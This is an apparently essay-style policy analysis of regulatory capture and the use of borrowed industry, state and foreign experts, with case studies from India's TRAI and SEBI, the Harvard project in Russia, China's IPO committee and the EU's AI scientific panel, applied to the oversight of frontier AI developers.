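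Firms often write the first draft of the rules. In the EU, the association of grid operators started work in July 2009 on the technical code for connecting their networks, but the new agency for coordinating energy regulators was not due to begin work until March 2011. In Sweden, the electricity regulator endorsed the industry association's scheme for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament pressed for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's version. Neither example proves that the rules were bad, and the operators probably knew the grid best.

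Complexity makes regulators more dependent on industry knowledge. Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, capacity, and capture* describes how financial products became so complicated that regulators came to rely on the industry's expertise, which biased their decisions. After the 2007 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up large banks or limit which products they could sell. Supervisors can enforce blunt rules like these without understanding every product, which is part of their appeal.

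*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators can also come to sincerely share the industry's view. It opens with the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank over its late fees. During the case, the federal regulator for national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which freed Citibank from California's law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Kwak doesn't claim that anyone paid for this. He thinks regulators are more open to arguments from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Cultural capture can occur alongside the ordinary kind, and a ProMarket article on Kwak's work notes that it is harder to prove or prevent.

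Capture may be a particular risk for AI institutes because their researchers often trained with the developers' staff. But some of those researchers are harsh critics of the companies, so a shared background doesn't determine people's views.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A regulator may agree with a firm simply because it thinks the firm is right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that people blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, with little evidence. For example, scholars have often cited an 1892 letter as proof that the railways captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking the repeal of the law that created the commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter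 and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

Their own standard for capture is demanding. Regulation has to shift consistently or repeatedly from the public interest towards the industry's, and the industry's own "intent and action" has to cause the shift. Kwak is very suspicious of American bank regulation before the financial crisis, but he shows that even there the standard is hard to meet. Bad results don't prove that a decision was bad, because a reasonable gamble can fail, and many people believed at the time that deregulation would make credit cheaper.

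Analysts often skip the third condition. When large textile firms stopped opposing the American limits on cotton dust, the economist Kip Viscusi took it as a sign that the limits now protected them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss think that inertia, a political system that makes any rule hard to change, or public support could also explain it.

Mistakes that repeatedly favor a firm are better evidence of capture, because regulators who rely on the firm in good faith should sometimes err against it. In 1974 OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, used an estimate by industry consultants that limits on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, would cost firms $1 billion. The real cost was between $228 million and $278 million. A 1995 report for Congress found similar overestimates for cotton dust, lead, formaldehyde and several other hazards, as Agrell and Gautier recount. This pattern suggests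 capture, though firms may also have found cheaper ways to comply once the rules forced them to look.

Someone investigating capture would also ask where the regulator's analysis came from, whether anyone checked it, and whether the decision changed after the industry got involved. In 2003 the regulator of national banks received more than 2,700 letters about two proposed rules that would override state laws. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the rules, but the regulator kept the core of both rules. It can't have been simply unaware of the objections, but the letters don't show why it sided with the banks.

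For frontier AI the paper trail will probably matter more than the record of mistakes, because there have been few serious accidents to count.

### Whether checks matter more than knowledge

Jaitly and Shah doubt that showing regulators their errors achieves much, because they think officials respond to incentives. In their view, if the law lets officials threaten a firm orally or refuse a licence without giving reasons, those officials have little use for better advice. Such powers also attract capture, because firms will spend heavily to influence a regulator that can decide which of them survive.

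So they would start with the law that creates the regulator. They want the law to give the regulator a narrow purpose and a board on which private citizens outnumber officials. The board would start and approve every new rule, and the regulator would publish the problem each rule addresses, the alternatives and their costs. The people who investigate a firm would be separate from those who judge it, and the firm could appeal. As evidence they point to India's appeal tribunals, which often overturn regulators' orders because of poor reasoning or unfair procedure. Those rulings show that the regulators do careless legal work, but not that they knew enough about their industries.

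Wren-Lewis's data support this more directly. He studied 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries between 1995 and 2007. Creating an independent regulator seemed to make firms more efficient where the regulator was well governed, and less efficient where it was badly governed. Corruption also did less damage to firms under a well-governed regulator. Firms tended to be less efficient the older their regulator was, which is consistent with Olney's view, although other things that change as an agency ages could also explain it.

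These results suggest that hiring experts into a badly designed agency is a poor investment. But a new AI authority that must publish a careful analysis for every rule, and can't do that analysis itself, has more reason to borrow the developer's. The problem with OSHA's cost estimate for vinyl chloride was who had supplied it. A board of private citizens would notice a missing analysis but probably not a wrong one. Jaitly and Shah's remedies would work better for AI if the law also required the authority to disclose who produced each analysis, and if the authority employed a few people who could recognise a bad one.

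## Staff on loan from industry, state companies and foreign advisers

Borrowing people who can recognise a bad analysis is much faster for a new authority than training them. It usually has to borrow them from the firms it regulates, another part of the state or abroad, because hardly anyone else knows the industry. Borrowed experts cost little and already know how the firms do their accounts and where they tend to exaggerate.

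But a borrowed official has two employers. A lender that picks the person can send someone who shares its views, or someone it wants to be rid of. If it also keeps paying the salary, it controls raises. When the loan ends, the official normally goes back to the lender, so their decisions at the regulator affect a future boss. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, firms have to show regulators that they keep their promises of later jobs, but a lender doesn't have to promise anything because the official already has a job to return to.

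The regulator may also have little expertise left when the loan ends. Someone who spends two years answering colleagues' questions takes that knowledge with them when they leave, unless the colleagues have learned to do the work themselves.

Staff on loan work under the regulator's orders and mostly influence decisions by preparing what the decision-makers read. This differs from sitting on a panel that decides cases, as auditors did on the committee that approved share listings in China.

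### India's telecoms regulator and the state phone company

TRAI regulates BSNL, India's state-owned phone company, and fills some of its own senior posts with BSNL officers. On 10 June 2026 it offered the post of secretary to Harinder Kumar, who was running BSNL's operations in the state of Maharashtra. The offer was for an initial two years "on deputation on foreign service terms", according to the official letter quoted in Telecom Live's *TRAI names BSNL’s Harinder Kumar as new Secretary* (2026). Foreign service here means that a government officer works for, and draws pay from, a body outside the ordinary departments. The secretary holds one of TRAI's key administrative posts, and TRAI chose Kumar while it was considering how to regulate internet television, according to *TRAI picks BSNL’s Harinder Kumar as its new secretary* (2026).

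Other BSNL officers had also moved to TRAI. In an April 2024 memorandum, the Department of Telecommunications released two of them, one as TRAI's legal adviser and the other for its Bhopal office (*Appointment of Shri Sanjay Kumar Gupta*, 2024). A third became a principal advisor that September. The head of BSNL's operations in Assam got a post at the same rank (*Ashok Kumar Jha appointed principal advisor at TRAI headquarters*). Kumar's predecessor as secretary came from the national identity authority but had also worked for BSNL earlier (*Government appoints Atul Kumar Chaudhary as new TRAI secretary*).

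The paperwork suggests that BSNL has little say in who goes. In February, TRAI (2026) advertised a senior post open to officers with, for example, four years in a high government pay grade. It accepted experience in finance, law or consumer affairs as readily as in telecoms, so the notice did not oblige it to choose someone from BSNL. In the September 2024 case, TRAI wrote to the department on the 18th, and six days later the department told BSNL's chairman to release the officer immediately (*Appointment of Shri Pushpendra Kumar Singh*, 2024).

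The department's influence over these officers matters more than the company's. They belong to the Indian Telecom Service, a branch of the civil service, and return to careers that the department manages. The department can end a loan early, because the 2024 appointments run for a fixed term "or until further orders", whichever comes first. It can also extend one, and in June 2024 it approved a fourth and fifth year for a joint advisor, according to *Extension of deputation of Shri Sanjay Kumar* (2024). The department has its own interest in TRAI's decisions because it oversees BSNL on the government's behalf. It also issues telecoms licences and approves TRAI's budget, as *Comparative Analysis of Regulatory Frameworks* by Dhiman, Parimo and Hallur explains.

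The same dependence exists at the top. A commentary published by ORF, an Indian think tank, criticises governments of both main parties for appointing career bureaucrats to chair TRAI, including two who had run the telecoms department. It also cites a 2012 judgment in which the Supreme Court said that TRAI's recommendations had given the minister a "handle" for selling mobile spectrum far too cheaply. This evidence suggests that a TRAI official has more to fear from the department than from BSNL, though the commentary is an opinion piece.

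This evidence shows that people who recently ran parts of BSNL now hold senior posts at its regulator, but not that BSNL gets favourable decisions. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of TRAI's rulings on BSNL with its rulings on private operators. Some of the individual decisions that people have written about suggest favouritism and others don't.

One of them went against both BSNL and the department. The department wanted to keep charging BSNL 1% of its adjusted gross revenue (revenue after certain deductions) for the radio spectrum its satellite services use. In December 2025 TRAI instead recommended 4% for every satellite operator, according to Priyadarshini (2025) in *No Special Treatment for BSNL*.

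TRAI also acted against established operators in older cases. Jain (2009) credits it with forcing down the price of leased lines, the dedicated connections businesses rent, over the objections of VSNL, once the state monopoly for international calls. That took more than a year, partly because a tribunal threw out TRAI's first attempt after VSNL complained that the regulator hadn't shared its data. In discussing the incumbent's abuse of power, Jain also cites TRAI's monitoring from July 2005, which listed 86 congested junctions between phone networks.

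The loudest complaint of bias is that TRAI favoured a private company. In a column for Rediff (2017), Rahul Khullar, a former chairman of TRAI, wrote that a decision to lower the charge one network pays another for connecting a call was "entirely in favour of Jio", a new mobile operator. If Jio's customers make 100 minutes of calls to other networks and receive 40, Jio pays for a net 60 minutes, and halving the charge halves its bill. Its rivals, including BSNL, lose that money. A lower charge may still have been good policy, and a former chairman isn't a neutral judge of his successors. But if TRAI was partial that year, it favoured a competitor of BSNL, the company that had lent it staff.

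These cases count against the simple view that an organisation that lends staff gets the rulings it wants. They are weaker evidence about less visible help, such as slow enforcement of a quality standard, which newspapers wouldn't notice. If TRAI published who drafted each decision, researchers could run a proper test by comparing the files that BSNL officers worked on with the rest.

### SEBI and the development bank

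According to Jaitly and Shah, the IDBI team that first led India's securities regulator, SEBI, consisted of Surendra Dave, Ravi Narain and Chitra Ramakrishna. IDBI was one of many institutions in the markets SEBI had to supervise, so a former IDBI official could work on most of SEBI's business without affecting IDBI much. BSNL, by contrast, has a stake in almost everything TRAI decides.

The knowledge seems to have stayed in the agency. Jaitly and Shah write that outside research groups find it hard to match what officials in Indian regulators know about their industries. Those officials tend to lack training in public economics, the study of when the state should intervene and at what cost. This fits a body founded by practitioners, who would naturally teach their successors how a market works before teaching them when to leave it alone. But nobody can attribute what an agency knows almost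 40 years later to three people.

SEBI also found ways to stop depending on loaned staff. Dhiman and colleagues (2014) describe how it advertised vacancies, selected staff by test and interview, and set up a training institute with a one-year postgraduate course. It could probably afford this because part of its income comes from industry fees, which TRAI does not receive. People from industry still led SEBI, whose chairs were generally career civil servants, former heads of financial institutions such as UTI's mutual funds, or both. But they took full-time jobs with three-year terms and had no lending employer to return to.

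### The Harvard advisers in Moscow

The best-documented scandal in this field involved foreign experts, even though they should be safer than borrowed industry staff because they have no job to return to in the country they advise.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, USAID, the American aid agency, had to help Russia build a market economy. It lacked the contacts and expertise, so it turned to the Harvard Institute for International Development, which advised governments. GAO's *Harvard Institute for International Development’s Work in Russia and Ukraine* (1996), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, found that USAID gave the institute $40.4 million without competition between December 1992 and September 1995. The institute's work included overseeing more than $285 million of work by other American contractors. The awards were legal, because USAID could skip the competition for an organisation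 that already had ties to the country. But they gave the institute "substantial control" over the aid programme, while USAID set no measurable goals for the institute and didn't always insist on the reports the institute owed.

Andrei Shleifer, a Harvard economist, directed the project from Massachusetts. Jonathan Hay, who had just finished law school, ran it in Moscow and became the main Harvard adviser to the securities commission that President Yeltsin set up in November 1994. Their contract barred everyone on the project, and their families, from investing in Russia. Even a savings account in a Russian bank broke the rules, according to *How Harvard Lost Russia* (McClintick, 2006), and Shleifer and Hay had to enforce the ban among their staff.

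From July 1994 Shleifer and his wife, the hedge fund manager Nancy Zimmerman, invested in Russia anyway. McClintick reports that they put $200,000 into a vehicle that bought shares in companies Russia was privatising under Shleifer's guidance. They also bought oil shares and registered them in the name of Zimmerman's father. Hay had someone who worked for the project research the market, then added $66,000 to the oil investment. The following year, while he still held oil shares, Shleifer wrote to Russian officials to support including oil stocks in a scheme that gave rich businessmen energy assets in return for loans to the government.

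The link to the securities commission came through mutual funds. In the summer of 1995 Yeltsin decreed that the commission would license them, and Hay promised to help Elizabeth Hebert, a fund manager in Moscow, start a company. She later became his girlfriend and then his wife. A May 1996 memo to a possible investor said that "the regulator wants us to be first". It added that Hay managed the legal team that had drafted the original fund regulation, and that this team would take part. In August the commission registered two of Hebert's funds, which let her company open before larger rivals such as Credit Suisse First Boston and Pioneer.

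The funds also needed a separate licensed firm to keep their records. When that firm's first backer fell out with the group, days before a government deadline, Hay's father sent $400,000, half of it Hay's own money, to save the firm. The firm's new owner had worked for the Harvard project until that spring. Hay advised the commission on its rules, but he had also helped one applicant through them and partly paid for the firm that the applicant depended on. Pioneer's representative in Moscow later testified that the news seemed to confirm his fear of special favours.

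People inside the project had objected. Richard Bernard, who had been a lawyer for the New York Stock Exchange for 16 years, ran the unit that supported the commission in 1995. He told Hay about no-show jobs and other abuses, and lost his post that summer. The same year, USAID held a competition for the work of advising the commission. The commission's director refused to accept the apparent winner, whose scores USAID had got wrong. USAID instead gave Harvard another $1.7 million, which effectively let the commission choose its own advisers at US taxpayers' expense.

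USAID ended the project in 1997, after its inspector general found evidence that Shleifer and Hay had used their influence with Russian officials to get licences and funding, according to USAID (2004). The American government then sued. In *U.S. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2004), Judge Douglas Woodlock found that Harvard had breached its contract but cleared it of fraud. He found Shleifer liable on one of five charges, conspiracy, and Hay liable for conspiracy and two counts of fraud. The judge rejected Shleifer's argument that the conflict-of-interest rules didn't cover him because he was only a consultant, according to Harvard Magazine's *Russia Case Progresses* (2004).

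In 2005 Harvard agreed to pay $26.5 million, Shleifer $2 million, and Hay between $500,000 and $2 million depending on his later income. Zimmerman's firm had already paid $1.5 million. Harvard Magazine's *Russia Case (and Dust) Settle* (2005) notes that none of the defendants admitted liability, and that Shleifer believed he would eventually have won.

The advisers had real expertise, and some of what they built worked. GAO found that by October 1996 a broker-owned trading system had 328 members, carried 40 to 50% of Moscow's over-the-counter share trading and covered its own costs. Russia's securities law of April 1996 came directly out of the project. The project also helped create five organisations to settle share trades, at an estimated cost of $14 million, but by mid-1996 only the one in Vladivostok was active.

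The brokers kept a system that they owned and paid for. The commission, which had relied on visitors, was still weak and had too few staff of its own. Market participants told GAO that the commission would need a much larger staff and budget to do its job.

### Advisers from public bodies

The International Monetary Fund can also lend governments long-term resident advisers on request, alongside short visits and courses at its 17 regional centres, according to the IMF's *Capacity Development*. An independent evaluation published by the IMF (2022) found that this work as a whole had helped countries build institutions in a very wide range of circumstances. Recipients and donors thought it was of the highest technical quality in the Fund's core subjects.

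This is limited evidence, because people who receive free help from an institution they may need to borrow from are likely to be polite about it. Their opinion of an adviser also doesn't show whether the office could do the work two years after the adviser left. The evaluators recommended changes to how the Fund monitors, evaluates and pays for its help, and better incentives for the Fund's own experts to stay.

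The European Union tried something similar on a larger scale when it prepared to admit new members. Under Twinning, which began in May 1998, a public administration in an EU country worked with its counterpart in a candidate country and lent it officials. Each project aimed to help the candidate adopt and enforce a specific part of EU law, according to European Sources Online. McClements (2004) reports that Twinning became the EU's main way of helping candidate countries build their institutions. Participants valued it, although some had reservations about how it ran. Candidate countries also had weaknesses across their whole civil service that a project in one office couldn't repair.

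There is little evidence that either programme built lasting skills, but their design avoids the worst features of the Russian project. The officials went home to public employers, which had no shares in the market to protect. Twinning also worked towards a fixed body of law, whereas USAID had given Harvard no comparable target. Outsiders could therefore check whether a candidate country had adopted a given rule and was enforcing it.

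Public bodies that lend staff have interests of their own, but they declare them. The EU wanted its rules adopted, and the IMF is a creditor of many of the governments it advises. A government that borrows an EU official knows what the official will recommend.

### Loans and job moves in AI oversight

Technical staff in government AI bodies have often left their industry jobs outright, like the researchers on a "tour of duty" at Britain's institute. Their former employers don't have to take them back, so they have more freedom than staff on loan, but most of the jobs they could take next are at the companies they test.

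Governments also have general schemes that an AI authority could use to borrow staff. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes several. British departments take temporary staff from private firms, and Singapore rotates its civil servants through companies while bringing industry staff into government. Canada has relaunched its exchange programme and aims to place 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in the public service. None of these schemes was designed for an office that supervises only a handful of companies and would nearly always be borrowing staff from one of them.

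People also move in the other direction. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, advises California on how to implement its frontier AI law, SB 53, including which companies the law should apply to and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. Six of its 18 writers and advisers had taken new posts before it was published. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, had joined OpenAI. Michael Chen had gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under the law. The other three went to a charitable funder and a research institute.

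This shows how small the field is, and that the same people advise governments, work for them and work for developers. It doesn't show that anyone slanted the report to favour a future employer. The report lists the moves and says that Cuéllar and Ball finished their work on it before they changed jobs. Its recommendations don't all favour developers. It endorses an approach that leaves companies to design their own safety practices, but it also recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

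Research on regulators who leave for industry is mixed. von Knebel cites studies in which firms preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because toughness is a sign of competence. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their final year. Both could be true if firms generally pay for expertise but specific job offers influence regulators just before they leave. For an official on a two-year loan, that final-year influence could affect half the term.

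### Recusal, cooling-off periods and pay

The usual remedy for divided loyalty is recusal, where officials stay out of cases involving their employer or investments. This would have worked tolerably for the IDBI team at SEBI, because few cases were about IDBI alone. It would work badly at TRAI, because a secretary who stayed out of everything affecting BSNL could not work on tariffs, spectrum or the rules for connecting networks, which make up most of the job.

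Frontier AI oversight is closer to the TRAI case. Suppose a developer lends a researcher to a national AI office. If the researcher stays out of tests on the lender's models, they would be testing its competitors' models, with access to their trade secrets and a reason to want harsh results. Staying out of those tests too would leave the researcher very little to do. They could still help build general testing tools and train junior staff, which would also leave the office with more when the loan ended.

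Even that work needs limits, because borrowed staff take what they learn back to their employers. A researcher who helped write an office's private test questions and then returned to a developer could ruin the test unintentionally, just by remembering what it covered. The phone company had much less to gain from knowing how TRAI measured congestion than a developer would from knowing the test questions. An AI office that borrows staff from developers would have to keep them away from its private test sets, and perhaps from its plans for unannounced checks. Evaluators whom a regulator sends into a company raise the opposite problem, because they see the company's secrets.

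Cooling-off periods prevent people from taking certain jobs for some time after they leave office. India's experience suggests that governments may loosen them when they block an appointment. The TRAI Act used to bar former chairs from later government office. According to ORF, a new government changed this to a two-year wait in 2014 so that it could appoint a former chair as the prime minister's principal secretary. Cooling-off periods also can't apply to ordinary loans, because the person is meant to go straight back to their employer.

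For staff who leave industry outright, a cooling-off period could deter the people an AI office needs most. Von Knebel makes this point about regulators in general, and the problem is worse in a field where models change within months. Suppose a researcher could earn £1 million a year at a developer, and the office pays £145,000, the top rate at Britain's institute. A one-year ban on working for a developer would cost the researcher £855,000 if they stayed on the office's rate, which is nearly six years of office pay. Few people would accept this unless the government made up part of the loss.

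An AI office could use a narrower, less burdensome rule by judging each move on the person's past reports, as De Chiara and Schwarz's work suggests. A researcher who had approved a company's model would have to wait before joining that company, but one who had found a serious fault wouldn't. Because this would reward finding faults, someone would have to check whether the reported faults were real.

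Higher public salaries help regulators recruit staff but do less to keep them honest. TRAI doesn't have to outbid private companies for its borrowed officers, because they move between government posts. Its difficulty is who controls their careers. The project in Russia lacked an independent person to check its staff's investments. Low pay clearly wasn't the problem, since Shleifer and Zimmerman together earned about $1.25 million in 1994, according to McClintick, and began to invest that year.

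An AI office would face the same problem if its staff held shares in AI developers. It could require borrowed and hired staff to declare their shares and follow the rule that Brundage and colleagues propose for lead auditors. The Harvard contract had a stricter rule, but Shleifer and Hay could ignore it for years because they were in charge of enforcing it. The declarations would therefore need to go to a body that the office's managers don't control.

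An arrangement modelled on Twinning would avoid many of these conflicts. Britain's institute, for instance, could lend evaluators to a smaller country's AI office, and they would return to a public employer afterwards. Lending evaluators would be harder than Twinning was for the EU, because Twinning officials had settled law to teach and there is no settled standard for testing a model. The lenders are also short of staff. Sending just one technical specialist to each of ten countries would take as much as a tenth of the British institute's technical staff.

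## Outside experts who take part in the decision

A regulator that can't judge a case itself can also let outside practitioners vote on it. An accountant with twenty years of experience auditing companies understands an applicant's accounts much better than most officials do, and may agree to serve a term or two on a panel without leaving the profession for good.

A panel member who wants to help an organisation they have ties to can vote in its favour, while an official on loan would have to persuade a superior. Panel members also learn what worries their colleagues and which answers satisfy them, which is information applicants would pay well for. A rule that keeps members out of their own clients' cases doesn't stop them from passing it on.

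### Auditors on China's listing committee

Until 2023, a company needed approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) to list its shares on the main boards of China's stock exchanges. CSRC staff examined the application, then a committee of officials and outside experts made the final ruling (Zhang, Wang and Zhou, 2024, *Examination disclosure, issuance examination committee connections and accountants' IPO market share*). Seven committee members questioned the company and its underwriters, the brokers that sell the shares, and voted. The company had to pass strict tests on profit, revenue and assets, but *Does Access to Equity Promote Trade* notes that members also used their own judgement, which made the result hard to predict.

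Committee members seem to have had a lot of discretion. The committee approved 89.8% of IPO applications in 2016 but only 56.6% between late September 2018 and mid-January 2019, according to Caixin's *IPO Review Panel Slashed by Two-Thirds* (2019). The quality of applicants may have changed too, but probably not enough to explain the whole drop.

The outside experts came mostly from accounting and law firms. The CSRC barred underwriters because they sponsor the applicants. It let accountants serve, but under conditions that look fairly strict. They had to cut ties with their firms and work only for the committee, and they could not review any company their firm had audited in the past two years.

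But a company could still hire an accounting firm whose partner sat on the committee. The partner would stay out of the vote, but could tell former colleagues what the other members were asking about, how to present an awkward matter in the prospectus, and when to apply. Zhang and colleagues think that even knowing other members' personal preferences would have been useful.

### Favouritism or better information

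Weak applicants had the most to gain from such help and seem to have looked for it. Hau, Zheng and Geng (2024), in *China's IPO Screening with Partial Regulatory Capture*, found that accounting firms with a partner on the committee attracted more clients that only just met the listing requirements, and that having a connected auditor raised those companies' chances of approval. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Agency conflicts in co-regulation*, also found that clients of connected firms were more likely to pass. Zhang and colleagues cite Yang (2013), *Do Political Connections Add Value to Audit Firms?*, among the studies in which less reputable connected firms got their clients approved and earned higher fees and a larger market share.

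A higher pass rate doesn't prove favouritism, because connected auditors might have picked better companies, or the committee might have had good reason to trust auditors whose work it knew. In either case, companies that listed with a connected auditor should have done about as well afterwards as other new listings. If the connection had helped weak companies get past the committee, those companies should have done worse.

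Over the two years after listing, shares in the borderline companies with connected auditors returned on average 45% less than ordinary new listings, and their accounts showed lower profitability. The 45% figure comes from the latest version of the paper by Hau and colleagues. The first version, *Discretionary Administrative Power and Conflicts of Interest in China's IPO Approvals*, gave 39%, so the size of the gap seems to depend on how they calculated it.

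Hau and colleagues also found no difference in how connected and unconnected firms audited companies that were already listed. This makes it less likely that the connected firms' clients stood out where the committee's judgement mattered simply because those firms were bad auditors.

The 45% probably overstates the harm from favouritism itself, because a company that barely qualifies is likely to do worse than an ordinary new listing whoever audits it. A comparison with similar companies that had no connection is fairer, and the first version of the paper did find that the borderline clients were less profitable than matched firms.

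Liu and colleagues are less pessimistic about the damage. They found that connected firms tended to choose clients whose overall quality was no worse than other applicants', because a scandal would damage the firm's reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit. Among these clients, the firms preferred companies that looked good on the measures a reviewer could see and were poor on those a reviewer couldn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that the connections made the allocation of listings less fair but no less efficient. This finding is compatible with the 45% figure if most of the connected firms' clients were sound and only a minority were borderline.

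The finding about hidden quality is the worrying one for AI oversight. Even if a panel never overlooked a failed test, a developer with a friend on it could learn which tests the panel cares about, fix the problems those tests would reveal, and leave the rest.

### What happened when the questions became public

In 2015 the CSRC began publishing its questions to applicants and their answers. Any accounting firm could then read what a committee member used to tell former partners in private.

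The advantage of a connection shrank a lot. Zhang and colleagues studied 2,158 companies that listed between 2009 and 2021. Connected firms charged about 10% more than other firms for a listing audit before the change and about 3% more afterwards. Before 2015, the accountants who signed for connected firms were also less experienced, with an average of 0.38 fewer previous listing audits than those at other firms, after allowing for differences between the companies. After 2015 the gap was 0.05. Presumably connected firms had to do better work once they could no longer sell access.

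Their estimates of market share show a similar pattern. Among firms outside the national top ten, a seat on the committee was associated with a share about 3 percentage points higher before 2015 and with no advantage afterwards, when the average firm in the sample had a share of 3.7%. These estimates are less reliable than those for fees because they adjust for each firm's revenue from listing audits, which is also what market share measures. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in 2019, the effect disappeared, which makes a gradual improvement in Chinese regulation a less likely explanation.

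If publishing the questions removed most of the advantage, much of that advantage had come from inside information. Publishing them would have been less effective at stopping members from trading votes, though the publicity may have discouraged that too.

The CSRC also reduced the role of outsiders in January 2019, when it cut the committee from 63 members to 21 and raised the share of its own staff from 52% to 62%. But officials can also be corrupt. In March 2026 China's top anti-graft agency said that it had sent a former CSRC official, Guo Xudong, for prosecution over alleged bribery, according to Caixin's *China’s Former ‘Iron Lady’ IPO Gatekeeper Faces Graft Charges* (2026).

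Meanwhile, China was moving to a registration system, in which companies disclose information and investors judge it. ChiNext, a Shenzhen board for growth companies, switched in 2020, and a committee run by the stock exchange replaced the CSRC's. Accounting firms held 28% of the new committee's seats, the largest share, and CSRC officials held 18% (Wu and Zhou, 2022). *Registration Reform and the Role of Political Connections*, the paper that reports these figures, compares 1,364 applications by private companies, on ChiNext and on the main board, before and after the switch.

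Companies whose directors had once worked in government or sat in a political assembly lost some of their advantage under the new system. But companies gained more than before from hiring an underwriter that did a lot of business with the accounting firms on the committee. A recusal rule that covers only a member's own clients would not apply here, because the member is connected to the applicant through the underwriter.

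The exchanges later copied the CSRC's solution. In December 2022 the Shenzhen exchange proposed that its review committees consist mainly of full-time members with experience in securities regulation (*SZSE Press Secretary Answers Reporters' Questions On The Management Measures*, Shenzhen Stock Exchange, 2022). A new AI authority can't do this yet because, unlike the CSRC, it hasn't had thirty years to train such people.

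### Making experts choose one side's figure

A regulator can also use outside experts more narrowly, as referees in a dispute between itself and a firm. Suppose the two disagree about a telephone tariff. If the experts can set any figure, they will be tempted to split the difference, which gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. Under final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for some salary disputes, the experts have to accept one side's figure unchanged. They choose the one closer to their own estimate, so an extravagant claim usually loses.

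Suppose the regulator proposes a fair tariff of 100, and the firm thinks the experts' estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. If the firm claims 120, it wins only if the estimate is above 110, the midpoint between the two offers. The firm therefore has a 25% chance of a tariff of 120 and otherwise gets 100, for an average of 105.

| Firm's claim | Tariff if experts split the difference | Firm's chance of winning if they must pick a side | Average tariff if they must pick a side |
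|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 105 | 37.5% | 103.75 |
| 120 | 110 | 25% | 105 |
| 130 | 115 | 12.5% | 103.75 |
| 140 | 120 | 0% | 100 |
| 160 | 130 | 0% | 100 |

If the experts split the difference, the firm gains 5 for every extra 10 it claims, without limit. But if they must choose one side's figure, the firm does best by claiming 120 and gains nothing by claiming 140 or more.

The rule works better the more the experts know, because the firm has less room to exaggerate. If the firm expected the experts' estimate to fall between 90 and 110, its best claim would be 110 and the average tariff would be 102.5.

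It also doesn't make up for a regulator's inability to do its own calculation. If the regulator had proposed 60 because it misread the firm's costs, the firm could claim 120 and win 75% of the time. So a regulator would need a few people who can produce a defensible figure, though fewer than it would need to persuade a court that the figure was exactly right.

Few disputes about frontier AI are about a single figure. If a regulator and a developer disagreed over how much computing power went into training a model, and the answer determined whether extra duties applied, experts could pick the more convincing estimate. That wouldn't work well for deciding whether a safeguard that takes several hours to break is good enough. Experts who had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" couldn't give the most useful answer, which is usually that the model is safe enough under certain conditions.

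How the referees are chosen matters as much as the rule they follow. If each side names one expert and those two agree on a third, the third effectively decides, and a firm that appears in many disputes will learn which candidates tend to favor it. A standing panel with long terms and a neutral appointing body makes that harder, but in a field with very few experts, the same people would still be chosen repeatedly.

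### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union lets outside experts advise and issue alerts, but not make decisions. It appointed its scientific panel of 60 in June 2026, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The panel has more members than the AI Office's safety unit has staff.

Article 68 of the AI Act tasks the panel with advising the office. Its members help develop ways to evaluate general-purpose models, advise on which models pose systemic risks (risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market), and warn the office about these risks. National market surveillance authorities can also ask the panel for help.

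Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" without being asked if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The Commission may then evaluate the model, with panel members as evaluators if it chooses, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer when the panel needs it for its own work.

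The conflict rules are stricter than China's were. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so a developer's employee could not join and step aside only from that developer's cases. Members can't take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. An equivalent independence rule would have barred the CSRC from appointing partners of firms that audited applicants.

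This protection has the drawback of excluding the developers' own staff, and it leaves weaker ties in place. An independent academic may have former students at a developer, want free computing power from it, or hope to work there in two years. Public declarations help more with ties that members can list, such as former students, than with what members hope to get from a developer.

The panel's members, like the referees in a tariff dispute, should have no stake in who wins. But like the Chinese committee's members, they come from a small profession whose other members work for the applicants. The panel has less formal power than either group, which limits what a developer could gain by influencing one member but also means that a correct warning may lead to nothing. If the Commission's own staff can't tell good advice from bad, the experts will in effect make the decision.

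Members who help design evaluations will learn test questions that would be very valuable to a developer. The CSRC could publish its questions because a company can't honestly improve its accounts by knowing which line an official will ask about. The AI Office has to keep its test questions private, but it could publish its criteria, the panel's advice and its reasons for following or rejecting that advice. Developers would then benefit much less from having a friend on the panel.

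The office would do better to limit who sees the test questions themselves. If only five of the 60 members saw the private tests for a given model, the office could investigate a leak by asking those five, but it would probably never find the source if all 60 had seen them.

Favouritism would also be harder to detect than in China, where Hau and colleagues could look up what happened to a company's shares. AI models have no equivalent record. The office could instead have two members, one with past ties to the developer and one without, separately assess each model in a sample. If members with ties were consistently more lenient, the office would have evidence of bias without waiting for an accident. This would double the expert time needed for each of those models, which 60 members could probably spare but a national office with five advisers could not.

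## Private auditors and brokers in bank and securities supervision

A regulator too small to examine every firm can make private companies do some of the examining. Banks already hire auditors, and companies that sell shares already go through brokers. The regulator can license these intermediaries, demand reports from them, and make them pay when a report is false. If ten brokers handle the shares of 300 companies, a regulator that could never supervise all the companies can probably supervise the brokers.

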